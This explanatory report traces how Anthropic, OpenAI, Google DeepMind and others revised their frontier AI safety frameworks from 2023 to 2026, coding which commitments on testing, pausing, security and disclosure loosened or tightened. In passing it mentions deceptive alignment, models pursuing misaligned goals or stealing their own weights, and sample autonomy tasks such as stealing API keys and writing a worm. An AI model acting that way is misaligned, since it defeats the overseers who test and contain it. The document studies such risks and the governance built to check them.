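# How AI companies revised their frontier safety frameworks between the Seoul pledge and the EU code

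## What a frontier safety framework is, and where the texts stood in May 2024

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company describes how it tests its most capable models for severe, mostly catastrophic risks and what it will do about the results. Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, defined catastrophic harm in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as harm on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one, and nine of them had included capability thresholds, which describe a dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. The frameworks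 most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

Companies wrote the early frameworks voluntarily and could revise them without outside approval. The revisions matter because a promise to withhold a dangerous model is less reliable if the company can weaken it before developing such a model.

### One model's path through a framework

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes four components of a typical framework. The company identifies how its systems could cause a catastrophe, gathers evidence about what a given system can do, specifies the safety measures required at each level of capability, and sets up ways to make sure it keeps its commitments.

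A model may develop a dangerous ability during training, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, so companies test at intervals instead of waiting for release. They usually measure these intervals in effective compute, roughly the computing power that training would have taken with no improvement in methods. Anthropic promised a round of tests after every fourfold increase and every three months. OpenAI promised one whenever effective compute more than doubled, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Google DeepMind was aiming to test after every sixfold increase, according to its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024).

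To run the test, the company might recruit students with some undergraduate biology, set them all the same written task, and give them all a search engine but only half of them the model. OpenAI sketched a comparison of this kind. The testers use a version of the model without safety training, or one they have tuned for the misuse in question, because refusals would otherwise hide what the model can do.

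If the students with the model do much better, the company compares the result with its capability threshold. OpenAI's "high" grade covers a model whose help would let anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a biological or similar threat. No formula determines which test scores meet that definition, and OpenAI's sample scorecard had the letters X and Y in place of percentages. People at the company have to judge whether the gap between the two groups of students shows that the model would give people that ability.

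Testing at intervals also means that a model could reach a dangerous level between two tests. Anthropic therefore aimed for tests that would come out positive while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the level that worried the company. A model that just misses a positive result is at about one-sixth of that level. By the next test its effective compute has grown fourfold, to about two-thirds of the level, so the company still has time to stop. The calculation depends on testers drawing out nearly everything the model can do, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on a model's abilities.

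Suppose the invented model has crossed the threshold. The company must protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft, because a thief could strip out the safety training. It must also limit misuse by training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, or restricting access to vetted customers. Anthropic's policy then required that world-class experts attack the protected model and fail to extract anything that would significantly help someone planning a mass killing. The company estimated that this testing would take at least many dozens of hours per topic.

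At OpenAI, a Preparedness team wrote up the evidence, and a Safety Advisory Group with members from across the company reviewed it and recommended a course of action. The chief executive or a designee made the decision, which the board of directors could reverse. The advisory group had no veto, since OpenAI's leaders could act without it. The decision was to depend on the model's risk grade after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model graded "medium" or below, could keep developing but not release one graded "high", and could neither release nor keep developing one graded "critical".

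Under a pause commitment, a company has to stop if its safeguards are not ready. In a statement titled *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy. Anthropic would first halt training while staff worked out whether an alarm was false. If it was, they would write better tests and amend the policy before resuming. Otherwise, they would not resume until the protections for the next level were in place, and if the model had already overshot that level, they would lock down the weights and call in senior executives to consider deleting them. OpenAI described a pause as a potentially necessary last resort.

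On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had placed at the critical level for cybersecurity, which required the company to apply stronger safeguards.

### Three frameworks and a pledge

Anthropic based its Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0, of September 2023, on a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. Each level pairs dangerous capabilities with measures to contain the model and measures to govern its use. The company defined the levels up to ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

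OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Beta), from December 2023, sets four levels of risk, from low to critical, for each of four Tracked Categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI committed to grading its models in every category twice, once with safeguards and once without.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 1.0, dated 17 May 2024, centres on capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It ranks the protection of model weights from 0 to 4 and, on a separate scale, deployment safeguards from 0 to 3. The company postponed a plan for matching CCLs to these levels, and aimed to have the framework in operation by early 2025.

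Four days after Google DeepMind's text appeared, sixteen companies signed the Seoul pledge at a summit there. Its text is in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu, and METR counts four more companies that joined later. Each promised to publish a framework on severe risks by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how the company would stay below them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. The signatories chose their own thresholds, and could change their approach if they publicly explained the changes and their reasons. The period ends with the EU code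 of July 2025, whose signatories must keep a framework.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of how companies announce changes to their frameworks, collected and dated the public versions.

| Date | Company | Version |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 |
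| **21 May 2024** | **Sixteen companies** | **Seoul pledge** |
| 17 June 2024 | Naver | AI Safety Framework |
| 2 July 2024 | Magic | AGI Readiness Policy |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0 |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 |
| 6–17 February 2025 | G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (draft), Cohere, NVIDIA | First frameworks |
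| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.1 |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 |
| **July 2025** | **European Union** | **EU code** |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI | Risk Management Framework |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 |
| 30 December 2025 | xAI | Revised framework |
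| February 2026 | Microsoft | Revised Frontier Governance Framework |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 |
| 7 April 2026 | Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
| April–July 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1 to 3.4 |
| 30 June 2026 | xAI | Revised framework |
| 7 July 2026 | Naver | AI Safety Framework 2.0 |

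Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its framework as current on its policy page on 2 December 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was working on a replacement for version 2 of its framework by August 2026.

### How to tell loosening from tightening

A revision can touch every page of a framework and alter no promise. Zhu treats a change to a commitment as material only if it alters at least one of six things:

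- scope: which models, risks or situations the commitment covers
- threshold: the result or event that triggers it
- actor: who has to carry it out
- strength of obligation: how firmly the company binds itself
- disclosure: what the company reveals, and to whom
- consequence: what the company must do once the trigger fires

A change is a loosening if it makes the commitment less binding in one of these respects, and a tightening if it makes the commitment more binding.

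The strength of a commitment depends mostly on its verb. Zhu ranks "must", "will" and "commit to" highest, along with plain statements of practice in the present tense. Next come "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally recommendations. The wording determines what counts as a breach. A company that writes "we will test every model" is in breach as soon as it leaves one untested. If it "aims to" test, it is in breach only if it doesn't try, which an outsider can hardly prove, and if it "may" test, it cannot be in breach at all.

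Google DeepMind wrote in the first version of its framework that frontier models "are tested periodically", but in the same passage it committed less firmly to a schedule, only "aiming to" test them at every sixfold increase in effective compute. Its pause commitment was also looser than Anthropic's. If safeguards were not ready, Google DeepMind would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. Because the companies started from different positions, Google DeepMind's text could still be looser than Anthropic's even after Google DeepMind tightened its commitments and Anthropic loosened its own.

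An invented clause can go through two revisions. In version 1 a company writes:

> Before releasing any frontier model, we will have an outside laboratory test whether it helps novices make a known biological weapon. We will publish the results, and we will withhold the model if novices succeed twice as often with it as with a search engine.

Version 2 loosens the clause:

> Before releasing a major new frontier model, we aim to test whether it helps novices make a known biological weapon. We may publish a summary of the results, and we will add safeguards if the model gives novices substantial help.

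Then, perhaps after criticism, version 3 tightens it:

> Before releasing any frontier model or using it inside the company, we will have an outside laboratory test whether it helps novices make a known biological weapon. We will publish the results, and we will withhold the model if it gives novices substantial help.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any frontier model, before release | Major new models, before release | Any frontier model, before release or internal use |
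| Threshold | Twice the success rate | "Substantial help" | "Substantial help" |
| Actor | Outside laboratory | Unstated | Outside laboratory |
| Strength | Will | Aim to, may | Will |
| Disclosure | Results | A summary, perhaps | Results |
| Consequence | Model withheld | Safeguards added | Model withheld |

Version 3 is tighter than version 2 in five respects and looser in none. Compared with version 1, it has a wider scope, but it drops the number and lets the company decide how much help is substantial. Whether version 3 is tighter or looser therefore depends on which earlier version it is compared with. Zhu compares each version with the one before it and codes a commitment as weakened if it is tightened in some ways and loosened in others. This rule biases any total towards loosening.

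When a company promises to test for dangers "including" cyberattacks, Zhu reads the list as part of the promise, so deleting cyberattacks is a material change. Zhu reads items after "for example" as illustrations that the promise doesn't depend on.

A company can also move a clause from its framework to another document and continue to honour it. Anthropic dropped its clauses on security audits from version 3.0, but Zhu found related wording in a separate compliance document. Zhu codes such a clause as relocated, not removed. Anthropic's first policy required the board to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. A clause moved to a document without such a rule becomes easier to change, even if its wording stays the same in the move.

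A framework's length doesn't measure its strictness. Google DeepMind's first version described nine levels of security and deployment safeguards without committing to a particular level for any critical capability level (CCL). OpenAI listed several ways of hardening its security under the words "This might require", so a longer list would not have committed it to anything more. Anthropic's commitment to pause takes up one sentence. A revision that adds pages of definitions and procedure makes a framework stricter only if it makes some commitment more binding.

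A framework's text and the company's practice need to be judged separately. Alaga and colleagues distinguish between whether a framework would keep risks at an acceptable level if the company followed it and whether the company will follow it. A company can test more often than it promised, or break a strict promise without ever rewriting it. It can also soften a clause to match what it was already doing, without changing its practice. The wording still matters in that case, because it is what outsiders can hold the company to. Zhu points out that an auditor who works only from the current version accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline.

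## October 2024: Anthropic rewrites its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic was the first company to revise its framework after the Seoul pledge. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024 and replaced most of the September 2023 wording. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic described the new text as "a more flexible and nuanced approach to assessing and managing AI risks". The company wrote that it was keeping its core commitment not to train or deploy a model unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The changes were in the clauses that put this commitment into practice.

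### The pause commitment

In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could comply with its safety procedures. The promise applied at every AI Safety Level, including levels the company had not yet defined.

The replacement passage covers only ASL-3. If a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that are not ready, Anthropic will "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, may approve interim measures that provide "the same level of assurance" as the ASL-3 safeguards but are faster or simpler to put in place. For a model on sale, the company might block some answers, send questions in a dangerous field to a weaker model, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. It might also move the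 model's weights to an isolated, single-purpose network. The two executives must share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust but don't need approval from either, and they have no deadline for replacing the interim measures with the full safeguards.

Anthropic can therefore sell a model that has crossed a threshold without the safeguards specified for that threshold, if two executives judge the substitutes to be as good. This is looser than the 2023 promise, though less so for models already deployed. Even under version 1.0, if Anthropic discovered late that a deployed model had crossed a threshold, it planned to stop taking new customers and, in an emergency, to add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing ones.

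The new text is stricter about what happens if interim measures fail. Anthropic will withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold, and if it cannot secure the weights, it "will delete" them. In 2023 it had promised only that senior executives would meet to consider deletion.

The revised policy kept the pause on training. Once a model requires ASL-3 security, Anthropic will not train another that is equally or more capable until that security is in place, and it will "pause training" if a model comes to require it during training. As in version 1.0, training can continue before the ASL-3 deployment safeguards are ready.

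Zhu codes the rewording of the pause commitment as a weakening that Anthropic did not identify in its changelog, and contrasts the 2023 promise with the clause on interim measures. The coding is fair for deployment and for the narrower scope. But Anthropic did not abandon the pause in 2024, since Zhu also codes the surviving clause on training as weakened in 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also treat the pause commitment as lasting until then. No version made the commitment irrevocable, since the company had always been able to revise its policy, as an Anthropic employee noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

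Anthropic did drop a supporting promise it had made in 2023, to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause in model training". In 2024 it promised to write procedures for a pause, rehearse them and warn internal stakeholders that pauses might happen, but it no longer mentioned money. A pause will be harder to carry out if the company has not budgeted for it.

### Capability thresholds and safeguards

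In version 1.0, "ASL-3" could mean either a set of safeguards or a model dangerous enough to need them. A model that met any one of the criteria needed the whole set. In version 2.0, the term refers only to safeguards, and capability thresholds are defined separately, each with a list of the safeguards it requires. A model that could help novices build weapons needs both the ASL-3 deployment safeguards and the ASL-3 security measures, while one that could automate AI research needs at least the security measures. Separating safeguards from capability thresholds made the policy more exact without loosening it, but Anthropic also changed the thresholds.

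The 2023 policy defined the autonomy threshold as a test score. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours. One was to set up a fake version of Anthropic's API and steal customers' access keys, and another was to write a worm that spreads across undefended computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic would then have to stop training until the ASL-3 containment measures were in place.

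In 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks of that length by itself. Reaching it no longer requires the ASL-3 safeguards. Instead, the company will run further tests and "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic said in the changelog that it had chosen the original threshold while it was still working out what the threats were, and that it no longer believed these abilities called for ASL-3. It gave no evidence there for the change.

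The new threshold for AI research is much higher. A model crosses it if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or if it causes a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, by multiplying the yearly gains from more computing power (4.2-fold), better algorithms (2.8-fold) and improvements after training (3-fold). At that rate, fitting two years' progress into one year would mean growth of 35 squared, or roughly a thousandfold.

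Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) pointed to practical problems with this number in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a clause-by-clause commentary posted when the new version came out. Nobody can observe effective compute directly, so the company has to infer it from noisy benchmark results. If it waits until it has seen a thousandfold increase in one year, progress will by then be even faster. He also calculated that if computing power kept growing at its usual pace, the other sources of progress would have to speed up 2.7 times, on a logarithmic scale, to double the overall rate. Their yearly gain would have to rise from the usual 8.4-fold to about 290-fold.

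Even so, Anthropic had not committed to this threshold before. In 2023 it had mentioned automated AI research only among its guesses about what ASL-4 might involve. The company now also expected to require a "strong affirmative case" about the risk that a model reaching the threshold would pursue misaligned goals. Stein-Perlman wrote that, apart from a note on autonomous replication, the new policy did not address models that scheme or steal their own weights. He was right that the old heading of "containment" had been narrowed to "security", but he overlooked the case that Anthropic expected to require on misaligned goals.

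Anthropic removed cyberattacks from the ASL-3 criteria in version 2.0. In 2023 it had counted any model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse as ASL-3. It had named cyberattacks and biological and similar weapons as its areas of concern, and required experts to attack the safeguards in both. In version 2.0 only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have a misuse threshold. Cyber operations are on a list of abilities that "require significant investigation", and the company may test for them before or after release. This change loosens the policy's scope, and none of the eleven items in the changelog covers it.

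The weapons threshold became more precise. Anthropic now asks whether a model would significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. It compares what they could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post thought the level of danger was about the same as before, but suspected the definition might leave out attackers with moderate expertise.

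### The tests and who judges them

The old policy scheduled tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. Version 2.0 replaced that schedule with a two-stage process. Anthropic "routinely" runs a preliminary assessment, and runs a comprehensive one only if the model is "notably more capable" than the last one it tested comprehensively. A model counts as notably more capable if it shows a fourfold gain in effective compute or if six months' worth of later improvements have accumulated. Otherwise no further testing is necessary, although the Responsible Scaling Officer may still order it.

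Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but changed how it would be measured. In 2023 the company suggested tracking a general measure, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In 2024 it planned to use automated tests in fields close to the thresholds, such as coding and science. This ties the trigger more closely to the dangers, although Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and kept the option of replacing it. The 2024 policy also dropped the explicit promise to evaluate models in the middle of training.

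Version 2.0 also removed the sixfold safety buffer. It requires the model to be "sufficiently" far below the threshold but gives no number. If testers clear a model that is only a threefold increase away, it can cross the threshold before the next compute-based test is due. The protection now comes from informal forecasts of how much the model's scores will rise with further training and better use. Anthropic acknowledged removing the buffer and said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise one.

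Another change favours caution, because an inconclusive test now leads to stronger safeguards where it previously might not have. Version 1.0 required stronger safeguards after a positive test. Under version 2.0, Anthropic has to make the case that a model is unlikely to reach a threshold, and if it cannot, it "will act as though the model has surpassed" it. To make that case, staff must map the ways someone could cause a catastrophe with the model, test a version without safety training, show that the results reflect the model's real abilities, and estimate what the next few months of progress will add.

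The same change gave executives more discretion. Under version 1.0, Anthropic could not resume training after a false alarm until the board had approved the amended policy. Under the 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the evidence is good enough, and they inform the board and the Trust before deploying the model. Anthropic wrote that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. That is a sensible reason to let staff choose the tests, but it doesn't explain why the chief executive, whose company earns money by releasing models, should help judge the results.

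### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic committed "to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models", so that it would always know which warning signs to look for next before building a model that might show them. Under the equivalent clause in version 2.0, Anthropic will check a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards against "the forthcoming Capability Thresholds" for ASL-4 before deploying it.

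Under the revised policy, Anthropic still promised to describe the next dangerous abilities and check for them before release. But it could now train an ASL-3 model before defining those abilities, and it no longer promised to publish the warning-sign tests in advance. These changes loosened both the trigger and the scope of the promise. The changelog has an entry on the changed meaning of "ASL" but none on the promise or its new timing.

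The omission drew little attention until May 2025, when Anthropic released its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not met the 2023 promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After publication, Anthropic said that its current policy did contain thresholds for ASL-4. It had introduced them in version 2.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), more than five months after the clause went out of date. That version's changelog also recorded the end of the older promise, according to a reader's comment under the article.

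### What ASL-3 requires

Version 1.0 contained some measurable requirements for releasing an ASL-3 model. Experts would spend many dozens of hours attacking the model, and Anthropic would log its use for at least 30 days and promptly fix a dangerous weakness, for example in half the time an attacker would need to cause a catastrophe. In version 2.0, Anthropic specifies the required results instead. Attackers with realistic resources must be "highly unlikely" to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. The company must fix weaknesses "promptly enough" and keep whatever logs are necessary. For internal use and for vetted outsiders, access controls and monitoring can replace the expert attacks. In the changelog, Anthropic called the new requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused".

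The ASL-3 security standard became more detailed in some places. Anthropic lists the attackers it must keep out, including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees, and expects to need 5 to 10 per cent of its staff in security and related work. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the company had put that share at around 8 per cent in May 2024, so the figure required no increase. The standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. In 2023 the company had promised that states would be unable to steal the weights "without significant expense". It dropped that defence, although its changelog said it had "clarified" which attackers were in scope.

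Stein-Perlman found another lapsed promise. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would publish a fuller list of its existing security measures once the research institute RAND had released a report on protecting model weights. RAND released the report in May 2024, but Anthropic never published the list. Alongside version 2.0, the company did publish specific plans for ASL-3 safeguards, including decoy model weights to catch intruders, but it labelled them "non-binding". Stein-Perlman still welcomed the plans, arguing that a company unwilling to commit to particular measures should at least publish what it intends to do.

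### New reports and outside checks

Anthropic took on several duties that outsiders or its own employees could use to check on it. For each comprehensive assessment, staff write a Capability Report with evidence of what the model can do and their argument that it is still far enough from the thresholds. When a model needs ASL-3 protections, they also write a Safeguards Report with their argument that the protections are sufficient. Employees can read summaries of these reports, and some get nearly complete versions to check for mistakes. Anthropic also promised to publish summaries when it deploys a model. In 2023, it had promised to share evaluation results "where possible".

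The new policy gave the Responsible Scaling Officer a longer list of duties, including approving training and deployment decisions, reviewing major contracts, investigating possible breaches and deciding how to interpret the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, took over the role from fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish. The officer had previously owed the board and the Trust a quarterly report on how well the company was carrying out the policy. The new version replaced that report with a duty to notify the board promptly of breaches that pose material risk and to update it "regularly" on substantial cases.

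Version 2.0 gave employees better protection. Version 1.0 called for an anonymous reporting policy only as part of reaching ASL-3. The new version requires the company to maintain an anonymous channel immediately, protect those who use it from retaliation, investigate their reports and correct confirmed breaches. Complaints about the officer go to one or more board members. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms, under which people agree not to criticise a company, in a way that could discourage anyone from publicly raising safety concerns. Any such terms must also allow people to disclose that the terms exist. Stein-Perlman would have preferred the company to give up non-disparagement terms altogether.

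About once a year, a third party will check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer can find that the company skipped a required report but has no mandate to judge whether a completed report reached the right conclusion. Anthropic will also consult outside experts when assessing models and safeguards, and will notify a US government body if a model needs more than the ASL-2 safeguards.

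### The shortfalls and the case for flexibility

Anthropic used the rewrite to publish a review of its first year. Anthropic listed these failures to meet "the full letter" of version 1.0:

- It finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval had ended.
- It replaced the sample autonomy tasks without amending the policy, which one reading of an ambiguous clause required.
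- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, the methods testers use to draw out a model's full ability. The missing ones included asking the model to reason step by step and keeping the best of several answers.
- In one field the evaluations were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

The company judged that none of these had posed more than minimal risk. It concluded from them that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its own compliance better.

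Anthropic's admissions only partly support the case for flexibility. Testers used the extra three days to improve their work, which suggests that the deadline was getting in the way of good testing. Anthropic also argued that a three-month cycle had led its teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones. That is a better reason for a longer interval than the missed deadline, which a short grace period would have solved. More flexibility would not have fixed the weak elicitation, because testers had left out standard techniques that the old policy already called for. Anthropic set a new minimum that requires testers to fine-tune a model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often, but the minimum does not include the two techniques Anthropic had admitted leaving out.

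Stein-Perlman accepted the six-month interval "for now" but objected to the word "routinely", which sets no limit on the time between preliminary assessments. If Anthropic ran one every two months, it might check a model after five and a half months, find that six had not yet passed, and not check again until seven and a half. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already required a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. Stein-Perlman asked him to state that commitment outright, and said he was less worried about late tests than about being unable to say what Anthropic had promised. Another participant thought the new clause set a deadline for starting an evaluation, whereas the old one had set a deadline for finishing it. Informed readers could not agree on what the wording required, which supports Stein-Perlman's complaint about it.

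He also disputed Anthropic's statement that the risk of "substantial under-elicitation" was low. In its evaluation report on Claude 3, the company had written that it expected to have "substantially under-elicited capabilities from the model". A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the update, corrected the company's statement, conceding that there had been significant under-elicitation. The employee added that the model had been so far from the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to have shown it crossing them, and Stein-Perlman agreed.

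Stein-Perlman withdrew one criticism about the replaced autonomy tasks. He had accused Anthropic of misrepresenting its ASL-3 threshold as only an early-warning line. Another participant reread the 2023 text and concluded that the threshold was a 50 per cent success rate on a whole class of tasks, while the early-warning line applied only to the five examples. It was therefore not clear that Anthropic had changed its policy, although the five tasks might have given poor warning. A model that would pass exactly half of all such tasks has an even chance of passing two or fewer of the five, which would not trigger the warning. The 50 per cent figure was less exact than it looked, which supports Anthropic's argument for replacing fixed tests with a broader case.

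Stein-Perlman also changed his mind about the safeguards. He first complained that Anthropic had replaced specific security measures with something vaguer. After reading the replies, he agreed that nobody yet knew which measures would matter most and that a company would waste resources by committing to particular ones. He added that a strong version of the flexible approach would need external auditing. He had already objected that the procedure for the most important decisions was little more than the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer deciding. A looser policy like this would do little to restrain a careless company, even if it might work well for a careful one.

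Anthropic's argument is therefore convincing for the choice of tests and safeguards, where fixed rules had become outdated within a year, but weak for the decisions themselves. The company gave its executives more room for judgement without giving any outsider the power to review how they used it, and the annual check covers only procedure.

### Which clauses loosened and which tightened

Most of the loosening affected the triggers for stronger safeguards and the consequences of reaching them. Anthropic mainly tightened reporting and accountability, but it also made an important change by tightening the burden of proof. The table's last column shows whether Anthropic identified each change in its changelog.

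| Clause | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Direction | In changelog? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without ASL-3 safeguards | Delay | Interim measures allowed | Looser | No |
| Pause on training | At every safety level | At ASL-3 | Looser | No |
| Deletion of weights | Executives consider it | Required if other measures fail | Tighter | No |
| Finances for a pause | Planned for | Not mentioned | Looser | No |
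| Time between evaluations | Three months | Six months | Looser | Yes |
| Fourfold compute trigger | General measure | Tests in relevant fields | More exact | No |
| Safety buffer | Sixfold | Informal forecast | Looser | Yes |
| Burden of proof | Positive test triggers safeguards | Failure to rule out danger triggers them | Tighter | Yes |
| Autonomy | Requires ASL-3 | Prompts more tests | Looser | Yes |
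| Automated AI research | Speculation about ASL-4 | Capability threshold | Tighter | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Part of ASL-3 | Under investigation | Looser | No |
| Defining ASL-4 | Before training ASL-3 models | Before deploying them | Looser | No |
| State attackers who target the company | Theft must be costly | Out of scope | Looser | As a "clarification" |
| Reporting breaches | Policy due by ASL-3 | Protected channel now | Tighter | In general terms |
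| Outside review of procedure | None | About once a year | Tighter | In general terms |

Anthropic also replaced the 2023 exception for extreme emergencies with a competitor clause, in a footnote. Anthropic promised in the new policy to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log", but the policy's changelog covers only what the company considered "the most notable changes" and omits this one.

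## February 2025: Google DeepMind's second version and the frameworks due by the Paris summit

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its framework on 4 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, the deadline set by the Seoul pledge. Seven other companies published their first frameworks between 3 and 17 February.

Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the post that announced the revision, lists three main changes: a recommended level of security for each critical capability level (CCL), a more consistent procedure for deployment safeguards, and an approach to deceptive alignment, the risk that a model deliberately undermines human control. In Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), Tom Lue, the company's general counsel and head of governance, said its tests and safeguards had to change because models had begun to gain ability from extra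 computing while they answered a question, as well as from training, and would soon work as agents that use tools.

### Security levels

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) replaced the company's own security levels, which it had not assigned to specific CCLs, with RAND's scale and recommended a level for each misuse CCL.

RAND's scale runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level describes the attackers that a company's security should stop. SL2 should stop professional hackers who attack opportunistically, and SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and SL5 is meant to withstand their top-priority operations. RAND also lists concrete measures for each level. Google DeepMind adopted only the principles because it expects the measures to keep changing, so outsiders have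 no checklist for testing the company's security.

| CCL | What the model can do | Recommended level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Substantially increase a low-resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) means | SL2 |
| Cyber autonomy 1 | Drastically cut the cost of attacks on poorly defended organisations | SL2 |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks at least tenfold | SL2 |
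| Machine-learning R&D uplift 1 | Substantially accelerate AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | SL3 |
| Machine-learning R&D autonomy 1 | Fully automate AI research at a competitive cost | SL4 |

The security levels are highest for AI research because a thief could use such a model to build more powerful ones. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind reasoned that defenders would also benefit from AI and that stricter security would slow innovation. It chose SL2 for CBRN weapons because it judged that attackers with few resources would probably fail to steal the weights. This assumes that the attackers would have to steal the weights themselves. A more capable group could steal them and post them online, and Google DeepMind warned in the same passage that a leak could be highly damaging.

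SL2 is also lower than the old scale might have suggested, because in version 1.0 Google DeepMind equated even the first step above ordinary industry practice with roughly RAND's level 3 or higher. But the company had not committed to any of those steps, so the new figures did not lower a commitment.

Google DeepMind described the security levels as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply", and added that its own security may often exceed them. The levels are not firm, since the company may adjust one if a model is no more capable than widely available models that have not contributed to severe risks, or if the benefits of releasing the model's weights openly outweigh the dangers.

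In the announcement, Google DeepMind calls security a collective-action problem. If one company secures a dangerous model while a rival leaves a similar one exposed, thieves will steal the rival's. This is a good argument for common standards, but Google DeepMind also used it to make its own commitments conditional. Its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Version 1.0 did not include this condition, and the announcement does not mention it.

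### The safety case

The new procedure for deployment safeguards is the firmest addition in version 2.0. It applies to every model that reaches a misuse CCL.

If a model can cut the cost of a serious cyberattack tenfold, Google DeepMind's staff first develop safeguards against that use. They then test the safeguards and write a safety case, which the company defines as an "assessable argument" that it has reduced the severe risks to an appropriate level. The case must cover how likely misuse is and how much harm it would do. A corporate governance body reviews the case, and general release "takes place only after" that body finds it adequate. After release, staff keep attacking the safeguards and update the case with what they learn.

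Version 1.0 had reserved this kind of process for the third of its four deployment levels. The second version extended it to all CCLs, and Google DeepMind explained in a footnote that this wider use was worthwhile. The obligation also became stronger, since the new text uses "will" and "only after". A general release without an approved safety case would clearly breach it.

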